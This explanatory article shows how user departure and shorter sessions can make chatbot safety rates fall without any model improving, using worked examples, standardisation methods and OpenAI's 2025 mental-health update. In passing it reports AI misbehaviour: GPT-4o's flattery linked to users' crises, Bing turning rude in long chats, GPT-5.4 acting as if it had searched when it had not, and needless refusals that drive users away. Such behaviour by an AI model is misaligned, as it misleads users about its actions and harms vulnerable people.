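# When a safety intervention changes which conversations exist to be measured

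## How a safety rate can fall while nobody becomes safer

After a company changes its chatbot to make it safer, it usually samples new conversations, marks the replies that break its written policy, and compares their share with the share before the change. Social platforms do much the same with hateful posts, and health authorities with deaths after surgery. A lower share naturally suggests that the product has become safer.

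A lower rate of bad replies after a safety intervention may not mean that anyone is safer, even when the counting is accurate. The intervention may also affect who keeps using the product, and how much. If the people whose conversations went worst stop using it, their conversations drop out of the sample and the share of bad replies falls, even though the model answers everyone exactly as before. Statisticians call this post-treatment selection because the intervention (the "treatment") affects which people or conversations appear in the data. The people who left may be better or worse off, but the sample contains no information about them.

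### What the rate counts

An undesired response here is a model reply that falls short of the developer's written policy for that kind of conversation. A live-traffic rate is the number of undesired responses divided by the total number of messages or conversations of a given kind from users in a period. It differs from a test score, for which the developer picks the prompts in advance.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers produced one set of such rates for ChatGPT. They used language models to grade only the final reply in each of 1.3 million real conversations, checking for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts and anything with a file attached, so even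 "all conversations" involves some choices about what to include.

A larger choice is the unit of analysis, which is what the denominator counts, such as messages, conversations, active users or people assigned to a group. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports rates by both user and message. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users active in a given week, but in only 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. These figures estimate how common such conversations are, not how often the model handles them badly, but the choice of unit affects both kinds of rate in the same way. Someone who writes one alarming message and two hundred ordinary ones counts as one affected user, but only one of their 201 messages counts as affected.

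The choice of unit also affects whose experience counts most. When a company divides total bad replies by total conversations, it in effect averages users' individual rates, weighted by use, as *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) points out. The result therefore depends mostly on heavy users. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Measure Your App*, tested how much this matters at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They computed 8,338 measures of app performance from 152 experiments in two ways, once pooling all events and once weighting users equally. In about 10% of cases, the two versions disagreed on the direction of the effect or on whether it was statistically significant. Snap's heavy users tended to have better phones. A chatbot's heavy users may differ from other users in ways that matter more for safety, and the pooled rate will then mostly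 describe the heavy users.

### Leaving, cutting back and moving elsewhere

An intervention can remove conversations from the data in three ways. Users may leave, perhaps because the new version refuses more or feels colder. Sessions may get shorter, either because the company has added a limit or a reminder or because users lose interest sooner, so the later part of the conversation never happens. This is why turn-by-turn rates matter for the length limits at Bing and Claude. Or users may have the same conversation on another service, where the first company does not measure it. This is called displacement, and it looks the same as leaving in the first company's logs.

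In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000 users in a month. The 900 low-risk users have 10 conversations each, and 0.1% of those conversations end in an undesired response. The 100 high-risk users have 20 conversations each, and 5% of those end in an undesired response. The low-risk users therefore account for 9 undesired responses in 9,000 conversations, and the high-risk users for 100 in 2,000. The overall rate is 109 in 11,000, or 0.99%.

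Now the company releases an update that it believes is safer. Suppose the update doesn't change the quality of the replies, but 60 of the high-risk users dislike it and leave. The 40 who remain have 800 conversations and receive 40 undesired responses. The company now counts 49 undesired responses in 9,800 conversations, so its rate has halved to 0.50%.

Finding out what happened to people requires following the 60. The right-hand column of the table does this by treating the original 1,000 users as a cohort, a group fixed before the intervention and followed afterwards wherever its members go.

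| What happens | Conversations the company sees | Undesired responses it sees | Company's rate | Undesired responses to the original 1,000 users, on any service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 11,000 | 109 | 0.99% | 109 |
| The 60 stop using chatbots | 9,800 | 49 | 0.50% | 49 |
| The 60 move to an app with an 8% rate | 9,800 | 49 | 0.50% | 145 |
| All 100 stay, but have 8 conversations each instead of 20 | 9,800 | 49 | 0.50% | 49 |

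If the 60 users who left give up chatbots, the cohort receives 60 fewer undesired responses than before. If they move their 1,200 conversations to an app where 8% go wrong, they receive 96 undesired responses there, and the cohort's total rises to 145. The first company's rate is 0.50% in both cases, so its data can't show whether the users' departure was a benefit or a harm.

The truth may well lie between the two cases. If 8% of conversations on the other app violate the policy, the cohort will have more violating conversations than before if at least 38 of the 60 users move there. If the other app's rate is below 5%, the cohort will have fewer even if all 60 move. But having fewer violating conversations doesn't necessarily leave users better off. The 60 had 1,140 conversations a month that met the company's policy, and some of those may have helped them.

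In the last row of the table, nobody leaves, but the high-risk users talk less, and the logs show the same 49 in 9,800. A count of active users would distinguish this case (1,000 users) from the others (940), which is a reason to publish the count next to the rate.

Measuring users instead of conversations has the same problem. Suppose the company reports the share of active users who received at least one undesired response. If each conversation goes wrong independently of the others, this share is about 7.3% before the update, since nearly two thirds of the high-risk users receive at least one such response over 20 conversations. After the 60 leave, it is about 3.7%. These figures are much higher than 0.99% and 0.50%, but they also fall by about half, because the denominator still includes only active users.

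### Splitting the change into behaviour and composition

Any overall rate is a weighted sum of the rates in the groups that make it up:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r is the rate of undesired responses within a group and w is that group's share of all conversations. In the example, low-risk users had 81.8% of conversations before the update and high-risk users had 18.2%, so the overall rate was 0.818 × 0.1% + 0.182 × 5% = 0.99%. After the update, the shares were 91.8% and 8.2%, and the overall rate fell to 0.50% even though the rate within each group stayed the same. The whole fall is a composition effect, meaning a change in an overall rate caused by a changed mix of users or conversations while the rate within each group stays the same.

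The remedy is to weight the group rates from after the update by the group shares from before it. This gives 0.99% again, which is correct for a model that has not changed. Demographers call this direct standardisation. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014), the actuary Neison seems to have devised the method over Christmas 1843, to rebut a comparison of the average age at death in different districts. The districts had different proportions of old and young people, so Neison calculated what each district's figure would have been with the age distribution of the capital.

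In practice both things tend to happen together: the model improves somewhat and the mix shifts. A formula that demographers owe to Evelyn Kitagawa, from 1955, divides the change between them. Sauerberg (2026), in *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change*, restates it in the form with average weights. For each group one computes

- the behaviour part: the average of the old and new shares, times the change in the group's rate;
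- the composition part: the average of the old and new rates, times the change in the group's share.

Summed over all groups, the two parts add up exactly to the change in the overall rate. Suppose the update improves the replies to high-risk users, from 5% undesired to 4%, but 60 of those users still leave. The company now sees 41 undesired responses in 9,800 conversations, or 0.42%, and can announce a fall of 58%. The behaviour part accounts for 0.13 of the 0.57 percentage point drop, and the composition part for 0.44. With the old weights held fixed, the rate is 0.81%, a fall of 18%, so the improvement is real but about a third of the size announced.

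The behaviour part depends on the weights. It is 0.13 points with the average mix and 0.18 with the old mix. Both are valid, but the old mix is the natural choice for estimating what the update would have done for the people using the product when the company released the update.

A change in the mix of groups affects the overall rate only if the groups differ in risk and their shares change. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* illustrates this with poverty in the United States. Race may explain much of who is poor in a given year, while a change in the racial mix explains little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, a chatbot could have a small group of users at very high risk and no composition effect, if that group's share of the traffic stays the same.

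Williams and colleagues tested how much the mix of real chatbot conversations affects misbehaviour rates. Using the same test set-up each time, they had GPT-5.4 write the next reply to conversation openings from its own period of use and to openings from the period of an earlier model, GPT-5.2. Changing only the openings changed the rate by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category of misbehaviour, so a halving like the one in the example is within the observed range. The openings also contain earlier replies by whichever model was then in use, so not all of the shift comes from users. They also found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within the life of a single model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

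Standardisation works only as well as its groups capture differences in risk. Keiding and Clayton retell a case from 1882, in which the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard asked whether doctors died young. From 1815 to 1870, there were 341 deaths among the doctors studied. Applying death rates by age for Denmark as a whole gave an expected 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. Using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside raised the expected number to 392, and medicine looked rather healthy. The expected number rose because doctors lived disproportionately in towns, where death rates were higher. A company that standardises by age or country may correct for very little if the risk follows something like loneliness or a history of psychosis.

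Selection can also happen within a group. Suppose that, of the 100 high-risk users, the 60 who leave had a rate of 7% and the 40 who stay had a rate of 2%, which still averages to 5%. After the 60 leave, the company sees its rate for high-risk users fall from 5% to 2% with no change in the model. Standardising with the old weights now gives 0.45%, which looks like an improvement of more than half where there was none. The method assumes that within each group the users who stay are like those who left, and this is least likely to be true when users leave because of the update.

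### Why random assignment does not rescue the comparison

A before-and-after comparison is open to many doubts, and the usual answer is a randomised experiment. Each user has two potential outcomes, one under the old version and one under the new, and the update's effect on that user is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both. But if a company assigns users to the two versions at random, the groups will be alike on average, so each group's average result can be used to estimate what the other's would have been under the same version.

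Suppose the company randomly assigns users to two groups of 1,000, each made up like the users in the example, and 60 high-risk users leave the group with the new version. An analyst who pools the conversations in each group finds a rate of 0.50% in that group and 0.99% in the other, even though the model replies identically in both. Random assignment made the two groups of users comparable, but not their conversations, because users decided whether to have those after assignment, and the version they got influenced that decision.

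*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains the error through an imaginary civics class meant to raise voter turnout. To control for political interest, the researcher compares only students whose interest is low after the class. In the group that took the class, the easily persuaded students have become interested and are therefore excluded, which leaves students who are the hardest to reach and probably poorer. The untaught group still includes its persuadable students, so the class may appear to reduce turnout. The paper shows that such a bias can have any size and either direction. In the chatbot example, if 500 low-risk users leave instead, annoyed by needless refusals, the rate rises to 104 in 6,000, or 1.73%, and a harmless update looks dangerous.

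The mistake is common among professional experimenters. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and found that 35 of them selected on, or controlled for, something the treatment could have affected.

On platforms too, a measure can change because the group being measured has changed. Xie and colleagues describe an experiment on Snapchat's notifications that had nothing to do with how fast the app ran. Many of the speed measures still moved significantly, because the new notifications had changed the proportion of users who opened the app. Speed could be measured only for those users, so the two groups being compared were no longer alike.

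Grouping can still be valid. Keiding and Clayton find in a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson the rule that one may condition on, or group by, causes but not effects. Simpson imagined a baby playing with a pack of cards and dirtying the red cards and the court cards most, since they are the most attractive. Colour has no connection with being a court card in the full pack, but a connection appears within each pile when the cards are sorted by how dirty they are, because dirt is an effect of both. For a chatbot, it is safe to group by a user's history before the update, but not by whether a conversation took place after the update or by a "high-risk" label that the company assigns based on what the user writes after it.

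A researcher who has to select on behaviour after the treatment can check for signs that the selection has biased the result. In *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019) randomised the accounts that Twitter recommended to new users, then analysed only the users who had followed all 20 recommendations. They checked that similar shares of each group had done so (between 1.8% and 2.1%) and that these users were similar across groups in country, language and device. They also argued that, because outcomes barely differed between groups, selection could have hidden a real effect only by cancelling it almost exactly. These checks are reasonably reassuring, though they say there is no complete solution. The same checks would offer little reassurance in the chatbot example, where 6% of one group is missing and the outcome has halved.

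### Conversations that never took place

The missing users can look like ordinary missing data, which chatbot trials do produce. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) tested whether chatbots changed parents' intentions to vaccinate their children against HPV. In its two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 people began the session but never answered the main question, compared with 11 parents who got no message and 9 who read official materials. Those who didn't finish had initially been very slightly more hesitant about vaccines. In the first experiment of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 participants dropped out of the debunking conversation, 3 dropped out of a conversation on an irrelevant subject, and none dropped out of the group that read a list of facts. The main analysis included the dropouts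 by assuming that their beliefs had not changed.

That assumption can be right or wrong because a parent who closes the window still has some intention about vaccination. But a conversation that never took place contains no reply, and for a user who had no conversations, the share with an undesired response is undefined (zero divided by zero).

Statisticians met this problem in trials where patients die, and call it truncation by death. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, considers a drug whose purpose is to improve quality of life after two years. The scores of patients who die before then are, Rubin writes, "not missing; they are undefined". An invented trial shows what follows from ignoring this:

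- 20% of patients would live with or without the drug. It raises their average score from 700 to 900.
- 40% would live only with the drug, and would score 600.
- 20% would live only without it, and would score 800.
- 20% would die in either case.

In the drug group, a third of the survivors score 900 and the rest score 600, for an average of 700. In the control group, half of the survivors score 700 and half score 800, for an average of 750. Comparing survivors therefore makes the drug look 50 points worse. Yet the drug adds 200 points for the only patients who would have a score whether or not they got it, and 60% of patients survive with it, compared with 40% without it.

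The corresponding users of a chatbot are the always-stayers, who would remain on the service with or without the update. In the example they are the 940, and the effect on them is zero. In a real experiment, researchers can't tell exactly which users are always-stayers, because nobody can see what a user would have done under the other version. Without further assumptions, the data give only bounds, the lowest and highest effects consistent with what was recorded.

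Filling the gap with a zero adds a value judgment to the data. Rubin makes this objection to giving the dead a score of zero, and it also applies to entering 0% for a user who left, which treats leaving as being as good as a month of faultless replies. One can instead change the question openly. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) does this with a study of American election officials, who answered emailed questions less often when the sender had a Latino name. The study was also meant to show whether the answers were less friendly, but an email that an official never sent has no degree of friendliness. Coppock instead asks whether the sender received a friendly email, counting no reply as a no. On that definition, the Latino name lowered the rate of friendly emails by 6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 when only actual replies were counted.

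For a chatbot, the equivalent is an intention-to-treat comparison, which counts undesired responses per person assigned to each version, including people who left. Recording zero for someone who left requires no judgment, because that is their actual count. In the example, the rate is 0.109 per person under the old version and 0.049 under the new. But this measures only how many undesired responses people received from this company, which the company could reduce to zero by closing the service.

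Measuring how the users themselves fared requires their conversations elsewhere, which may not exist. If the 60 users have given up chatbots, there is no rate to recover. If they have moved to the other app, their 1,200 conversations and 96 undesired responses are in a different company's records. Training material from ICH, the international body that harmonises the rules for drug trials, makes the same distinction between measurements that don't exist and measurements that are missing. A patient's death affects whether a measurement exists at all, and a trial's designers must deal with it when they frame their question. A patient who merely drops out of contact leaves missing data, which is a problem for the analysis. In practice, some departing users will quit chatbots and others will switch apps, and *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random* (2024)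 notes that few statistical studies have dealt with both kinds of gap at once.

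## ChatGPT's 2025 mental health update: a rate measured in live traffic

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was giving far fewer bad replies to people in mental distress. It based this partly on comparing the rate of bad replies in live traffic before and after a safety update. A change in the mix of users can distort that comparison. OpenAI also tested the old and new models on the same conversations, so a change in users could not affect this second comparison.

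In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so much that the company decided within two days to withdraw it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who went to hospital and three who died. In August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default, a model that validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and on 3 October it updated GPT-5 again.

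### The reported falls

OpenAI measured the effect of the October update against the 15 August version of GPT-5. It estimated that undesired responses in live traffic had become 65% less common both in challenging conversations about problems such as psychosis and mania and in conversations about self-harm and suicide. It estimated a fall of about 80% for emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the chatbot that crowds out other people or obligations. The table lists these estimates with the other figures OpenAI published that day.

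| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired responses in live traffic, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Users active in a given week who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Compliant replies in automated tests, August version and new version | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
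| Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The live-traffic falls are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a drop from 10% to 3.5% and a drop from 0.1% to 0.035% would both appear as 65%. The announcement also gives no sample sizes, margins of error or exact dates for the comparison. In the prevalence figures for self-harm, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people are counted in more than one column.

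Such rare conversations are hard to find. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to trade precision (the share of flagged conversations that are concerning) against recall (the share of concerning conversations that it flags), so it accepts some false alarms to get useful recall. Suppose that 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 0.05% of the rest. It would then flag about 500 ordinary messages, so only about 15% of the flagged messages would be real cases.

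If a company calculates its rate over flagged messages, the balance between real cases and false alarms strongly affects the result. Suppose 15% of flagged messages are real cases and the model answers every false alarm properly. If half of the real cases then disappear because those users leave, real cases fall to 8% of flagged messages, and the rate of undesired responses falls by 46% with no change in the model. OpenAI did not publish a precision figure, so outsiders can't tell how large this effect could be for ChatGPT.

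OpenAI warned that its prevalence estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods developed and as its users' behaviour changed. It did not apply this warning to the falls of 65% to 80%, but a change in users' behaviour would affect those too, because it would change which conversations the company was grading.

### Several changes at once

Besides introducing the new model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, started moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take a break, which may shorten sessions much as the length limits at Bing and Claude do. It credited the 65% fall for self-harm to the new model and the additional safeguards together. All of these changes could affect who talks to ChatGPT and for how long, as well as the quality of the replies.

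Some direct evidence suggests that a model's manner affects which users come back. Before the April 2025 release, OpenAI ran an A/B test of candidate versions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to return daily to the version that later proved too flattering. A less flattering model might lose some of those users, perhaps including the ones who depended on it most.

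The model can also change which conversations count as sensitive, because users respond to what it says. If the new version calms a user whose delusion the old one would have encouraged, the user's later messages may show no signs of psychosis and so drop out of the denominator. The remaining cases would then be harder on average, so changes in composition can make the live-traffic rate understate the improvement as well as overstate it.

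Rerouting also makes the rate harder to interpret. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users (reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a conversation turns to a sensitive or emotional subject, the system may send a message to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. The switch is temporary and applies message by message.

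Suppose someone confides in GPT-4o, and the system passes the most alarming messages to GPT-5. If GPT-5 handles them better, the person gets better replies and ChatGPT's overall rate rightly falls. But even if neither model changes, GPT-5's own rate may rise because it now receives these difficult messages, and GPT-4o's may fall because it no longer does. Some users who chose GPT-4o for its manner may also leave because of the switching.

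Hotline referrals pose a different problem because they can end a conversation for good or bad reasons. Messages stop whether the user leaves to phone a counsellor or closes the app because the referral felt cold. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article by psychiatrists and other researchers, cautions against assuming that abrupt disengagement is harmless. In psychotherapy, ending treatment early is associated with worse outcomes, though this does not show that any particular chatbot rule does harm. The article also notes that users may disengage if they find safety measures intrusive or rigid.

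### The same conversations, two models

A fixed-prompt comparison avoids these problems by running the old and the new model on the same set of conversations. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a set of conversations, each ending with a message from the user.
2. They have each model write the next reply to every conversation.
3. Graders mark the replies against the same written policy, ideally without knowing which model wrote which.
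4. The researchers compare the two models' shares of compliant replies.

OpenAI tested both models on the same set of more than 1,000 challenging conversations in each of the three areas and graded the replies automatically. Because the mix of conversations was the same, a difference in the models' scores can't be a composition effect. The share of replies that failed fell from 73% to 8% for psychosis and mania, from 23% to 9% for self-harm, and from 50% to 3% for emotional reliance.

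The size of the improvement depends on the test set. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports two self-harm tests. Compliance rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in the test on users' intent to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% in the test on instructions for self-harm. Failures therefore fell by about 45% in both, compared with about 60% in the self-harm test in the main announcement.

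Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. These reductions are smaller than those in the automated tests, but the two aren't directly comparable because the automated tests, like the live-traffic measurements, compare the update with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases. If their disagreements were random, they would make the two models look more alike than they are, so they probably don't explain the improvement.

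Outside researchers also found GPT-5 safer, although these tests may not all have used the October version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at MIT found that it handled simulated crises significantly better. The model still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, a problem close to the one where OpenAI reported its largest fall, as measured in live traffic.

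The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the new test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. If an old and a new model each failed in 5% of conversations, but never in the same ones, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100% on a test made up entirely of the old model's failures. The clinicians' ratings and the outside tests make it unlikely that this selection of cases explains most of OpenAI's results. But the rise from 27% to 92% does not estimate how much typical conversations improved, and OpenAI cautions that error rates in these tests do not represent average traffic.

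When tested on identical, difficult conversations, the October model follows OpenAI's policy more often than the August model. Some of the fall in the live-traffic rate is therefore very likely due to better compliance. How much came from a change in the mix of conversations is unknown, and it can't be calculated by subtracting one percentage from the other, because the test sets and live traffic contain different conversations.

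Fixed prompts have another limit in long conversations, because the user wrote every message after the first in response to the old model. The new model may be tested on a conversation in which the old one encouraged a delusion for ten replies. The test can't show whether the new model would have kept the conversation from reaching that point, or would have annoyed the user into leaving after two messages. Morrin argues that researchers should assess whole dialogues for this reason, since harm often builds up over days or weeks, and adds that a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful as a test once developers train on it.

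OpenAI did examine long conversations about self-harm and suicide, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. In its 40-turn test, the August model's replies got worse as the conversation went on, while the October model's held up better. Researchers can also simulate the user, so that each model gets answers to its own replies. Morrin describes one such system, SIM-VAIL, which combines five kinds of psychiatric vulnerability with aims such as having a belief confirmed, in conversations of up to ten turns. Anthropic has also built tools for similar automated testing. But researchers decide how long a simulated conversation runs, so they can learn little from it about which real users would have left.

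OpenAI's newer figures also come from tests on difficult cases. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that keeps short notes on earlier signs of danger, so that ChatGPT can recognise a risk that emerges across separate conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, "safe-response performance" improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These are internal results on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, so they don't measure changes in live traffic.

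The numbers 52% and 39% also appear among the clinicians' ratings from October 2025, but there they are reductions in undesired replies, not improvements in safe ones. If 52% is a relative increase in safe replies, its effect on unsafe replies depends on the starting level, which OpenAI did not give. A rise from 20% to 30% would reduce unsafe replies by only 13%, while a rise from 60% to 91% would reduce them by 78%. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes, so this change probably drove away few ordinary users, though people in high-risk conversations may feel differently.

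### Replaying ordinary traffic

A company can separate better behaviour from a change in the mix of conversations by running the fixed-prompt comparison on a random sample of its real traffic instead of on difficult cases. Williams and colleagues developed this method at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took recent conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Once the model was in use, they graded its real replies in the same way and compared the results with the forecast. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the live results.

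OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Williams and colleagues also compared the replay with tests much like those of October 2025, made up of prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where the live rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the tests did so 7 times, with ties counted as misses. Thirteen cases are not many, but the result is a good reason not to read the October test scores as forecasts of live traffic.

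Some of the replay's forecasts were also far off. GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, compared with a forecast of 1.7. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. This removed the mismatch between the model and the conversations, so any remaining gap between the replayed and live rates had to come from differences between the replay and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently. These differences caused most of the largest errors.

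OpenAI's October figures give the fall in the live rate but not the new model's rate on the old conversations, which a replay can supply. Suppose the old model's live rate is 2.0%, the new model's rate on the old conversations is 1.0%, and the new model's live rate is 0.7%. The live rate has fallen by 1.3 percentage points, or 65%. If the replay is accurate, 1.0 point of that fall comes from better replies and 0.3 from a change in the mix of conversations.

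The earlier finding that changing the conversations moved no category's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5 gives a rough idea of how much the mix might have affected these rates. The 65% fall in the first two areas is a factor of 2.9, and the 80% fall in emotional reliance is a factor of 5. Even if the mix had lowered each rate by a factor of 2.5, the new model would still have reduced undesired responses by about an eighth in the first two areas and by half for emotional reliance.

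This calculation is only suggestive. The factor comes from a different set of misbehaviours and from later models that reason at length, while the October update changed GPT-5 Instant, the default version. Users may also have reacted more strongly in autumn 2025, when OpenAI was deliberately changing how ChatGPT responded to emotional conversations.

A replay for the October update would also have had to oversample conversations with signs of psychosis or mania and correct for that afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest for rare risks. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 1 in 10,000 messages, so if 5% of the replies to those were undesired, the overall rate would be about 1 in 200,000.

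The replay covers only one reply per conversation, so it has the same problem of relying on user messages written for an older model. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Outsiders can try a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic.

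### Did people use ChatGPT less?

A change in who uses ChatGPT would make OpenAI's measured rate look better only if high-risk users had left or cut back. There are signs that ChatGPT use weakened in general. In October 2025 Turley told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's internal messages. The accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. BGR's *ChatGPT Will Support Adult Content In December* relays a report that OpenAI told investors that time spent in the app had declined slightly after the company began restricting content in August.

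The Information reported in early 2026 that the slowdown in growth began with the release of GPT-5, which some users found colder and less of an improvement than they had hoped. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had picked up after two more updates, which made the model warmer and better at work tasks. ChatGPT had reached 910 million weekly users by then, so the reports describe slower growth and shorter use rather than a mass departure.

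Outside estimates of daily time spent on ChatGPT conflict. *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?*, by Grant, head of research at the app-data firm Apptopia, reports that average use in the United States fell from 28 minutes a day on 30 July 2025 to 20.5 minutes in October. Among Gen Z users it fell from 31 minutes to 18. Grant's *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* adds that the share of ChatGPT users who also used the rival service Perplexity had doubled since July, though it was still small. But Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* puts use at 17 minutes a day in November, about 6% more than in March. Both estimates could be right if use peaked in the summer and then fell back.

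Even if the drop is real, safety changes are only one possible cause. The peak on 30 July came before the release of GPT-5, and Grant points to popular new image and video tools from Google and Meta. Ynetnews' *OpenAI misses growth targets as costs soar ahead of planned IPO*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, also attributes part of the slowdown in late 2025 to competition.

More importantly, total use can't show what happened to the people at highest risk, because there are so few of them. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. If half of them had left, the total would have fallen by less than 0.1%, too little to detect in any of these estimates. Yet their departure could have removed a large share of the conversations about emotional reliance.

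Heavy users might affect the rate out of proportion to their number. In research by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. A fall in heavy use could therefore remove many troubling conversations even if no one left. But 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. If those users left in greater numbers, the remaining traffic could have become riskier on average.

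### Where GPT-4o's users went

GPT-4o's users are the easiest group to trace, because many of them wrote publicly about their plans. OpenAI withdrew the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers after protests. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That share understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it. If about 5% of users were paying, as BGR reports for July 2025, 0.1% of all users would be roughly 2% of paying users.

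Not all of these people were emotionally attached to the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o and finds signs of attachment, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Other users complained that they had built their work around the model and lost access to it without warning. The campaigners were therefore at quite different levels of risk, and they are unlikely to be typical of GPT-4o users in general.

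Some of the attached users tried to move their companions to other services. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* (2026) describes them advising one another on how to do it, often recommending Anthropic's Claude. The Guardian interviewed six people with GPT-4o companions who, according to an extract on the link blog skybrian, felt that other models could reproduce a companion's memories and quirks but that nothing compared to GPT-4o. Others began building their own versions of the model, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in Fortune (*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). These accounts show that displacement happened, but not how many people moved, stayed with ChatGPT or gave up chatbots.

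People could also keep using GPT-4o itself through OpenAI's API, which lets developers build the company's models into their own software, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. 量子位 (QbitAI)'s *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign to save the model eight months after its withdrawal, describes a supporter still holding live video conversations with GPT-4o in October 2026. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI was then about to switch off the oldest API version, and the remaining versions are due to be switched off on 14 January 2027.

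Displacement can happen within a single company. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to an app that uses OpenAI's API may get the same replies from the same model, but Williams and colleagues exclude API traffic from their rates. If OpenAI measures its mental health figures on similar data, such a move would lower ChatGPT's live-traffic rate without changing the person's conversations.

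## Limits on conversation length at Bing and Claude

A company that cuts conversations short can remove part of them from its data without losing any users. In February 2023 Microsoft limited the length of chats with the new Bing, its search engine with an added chatbot. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations. Both measures remove the later part of some conversations, where the worst replies often appear.

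### Bing's five-turn cap

Bing's chatbot had no turn limit when Microsoft first let testers use it. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports that some testers soon complained of inaccurate or outright rude replies. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published after a week of testing, said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft suspected this happened because a long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Getting the model to copy a user's tone took a lot of prompting, so Microsoft expected most users never to see it.

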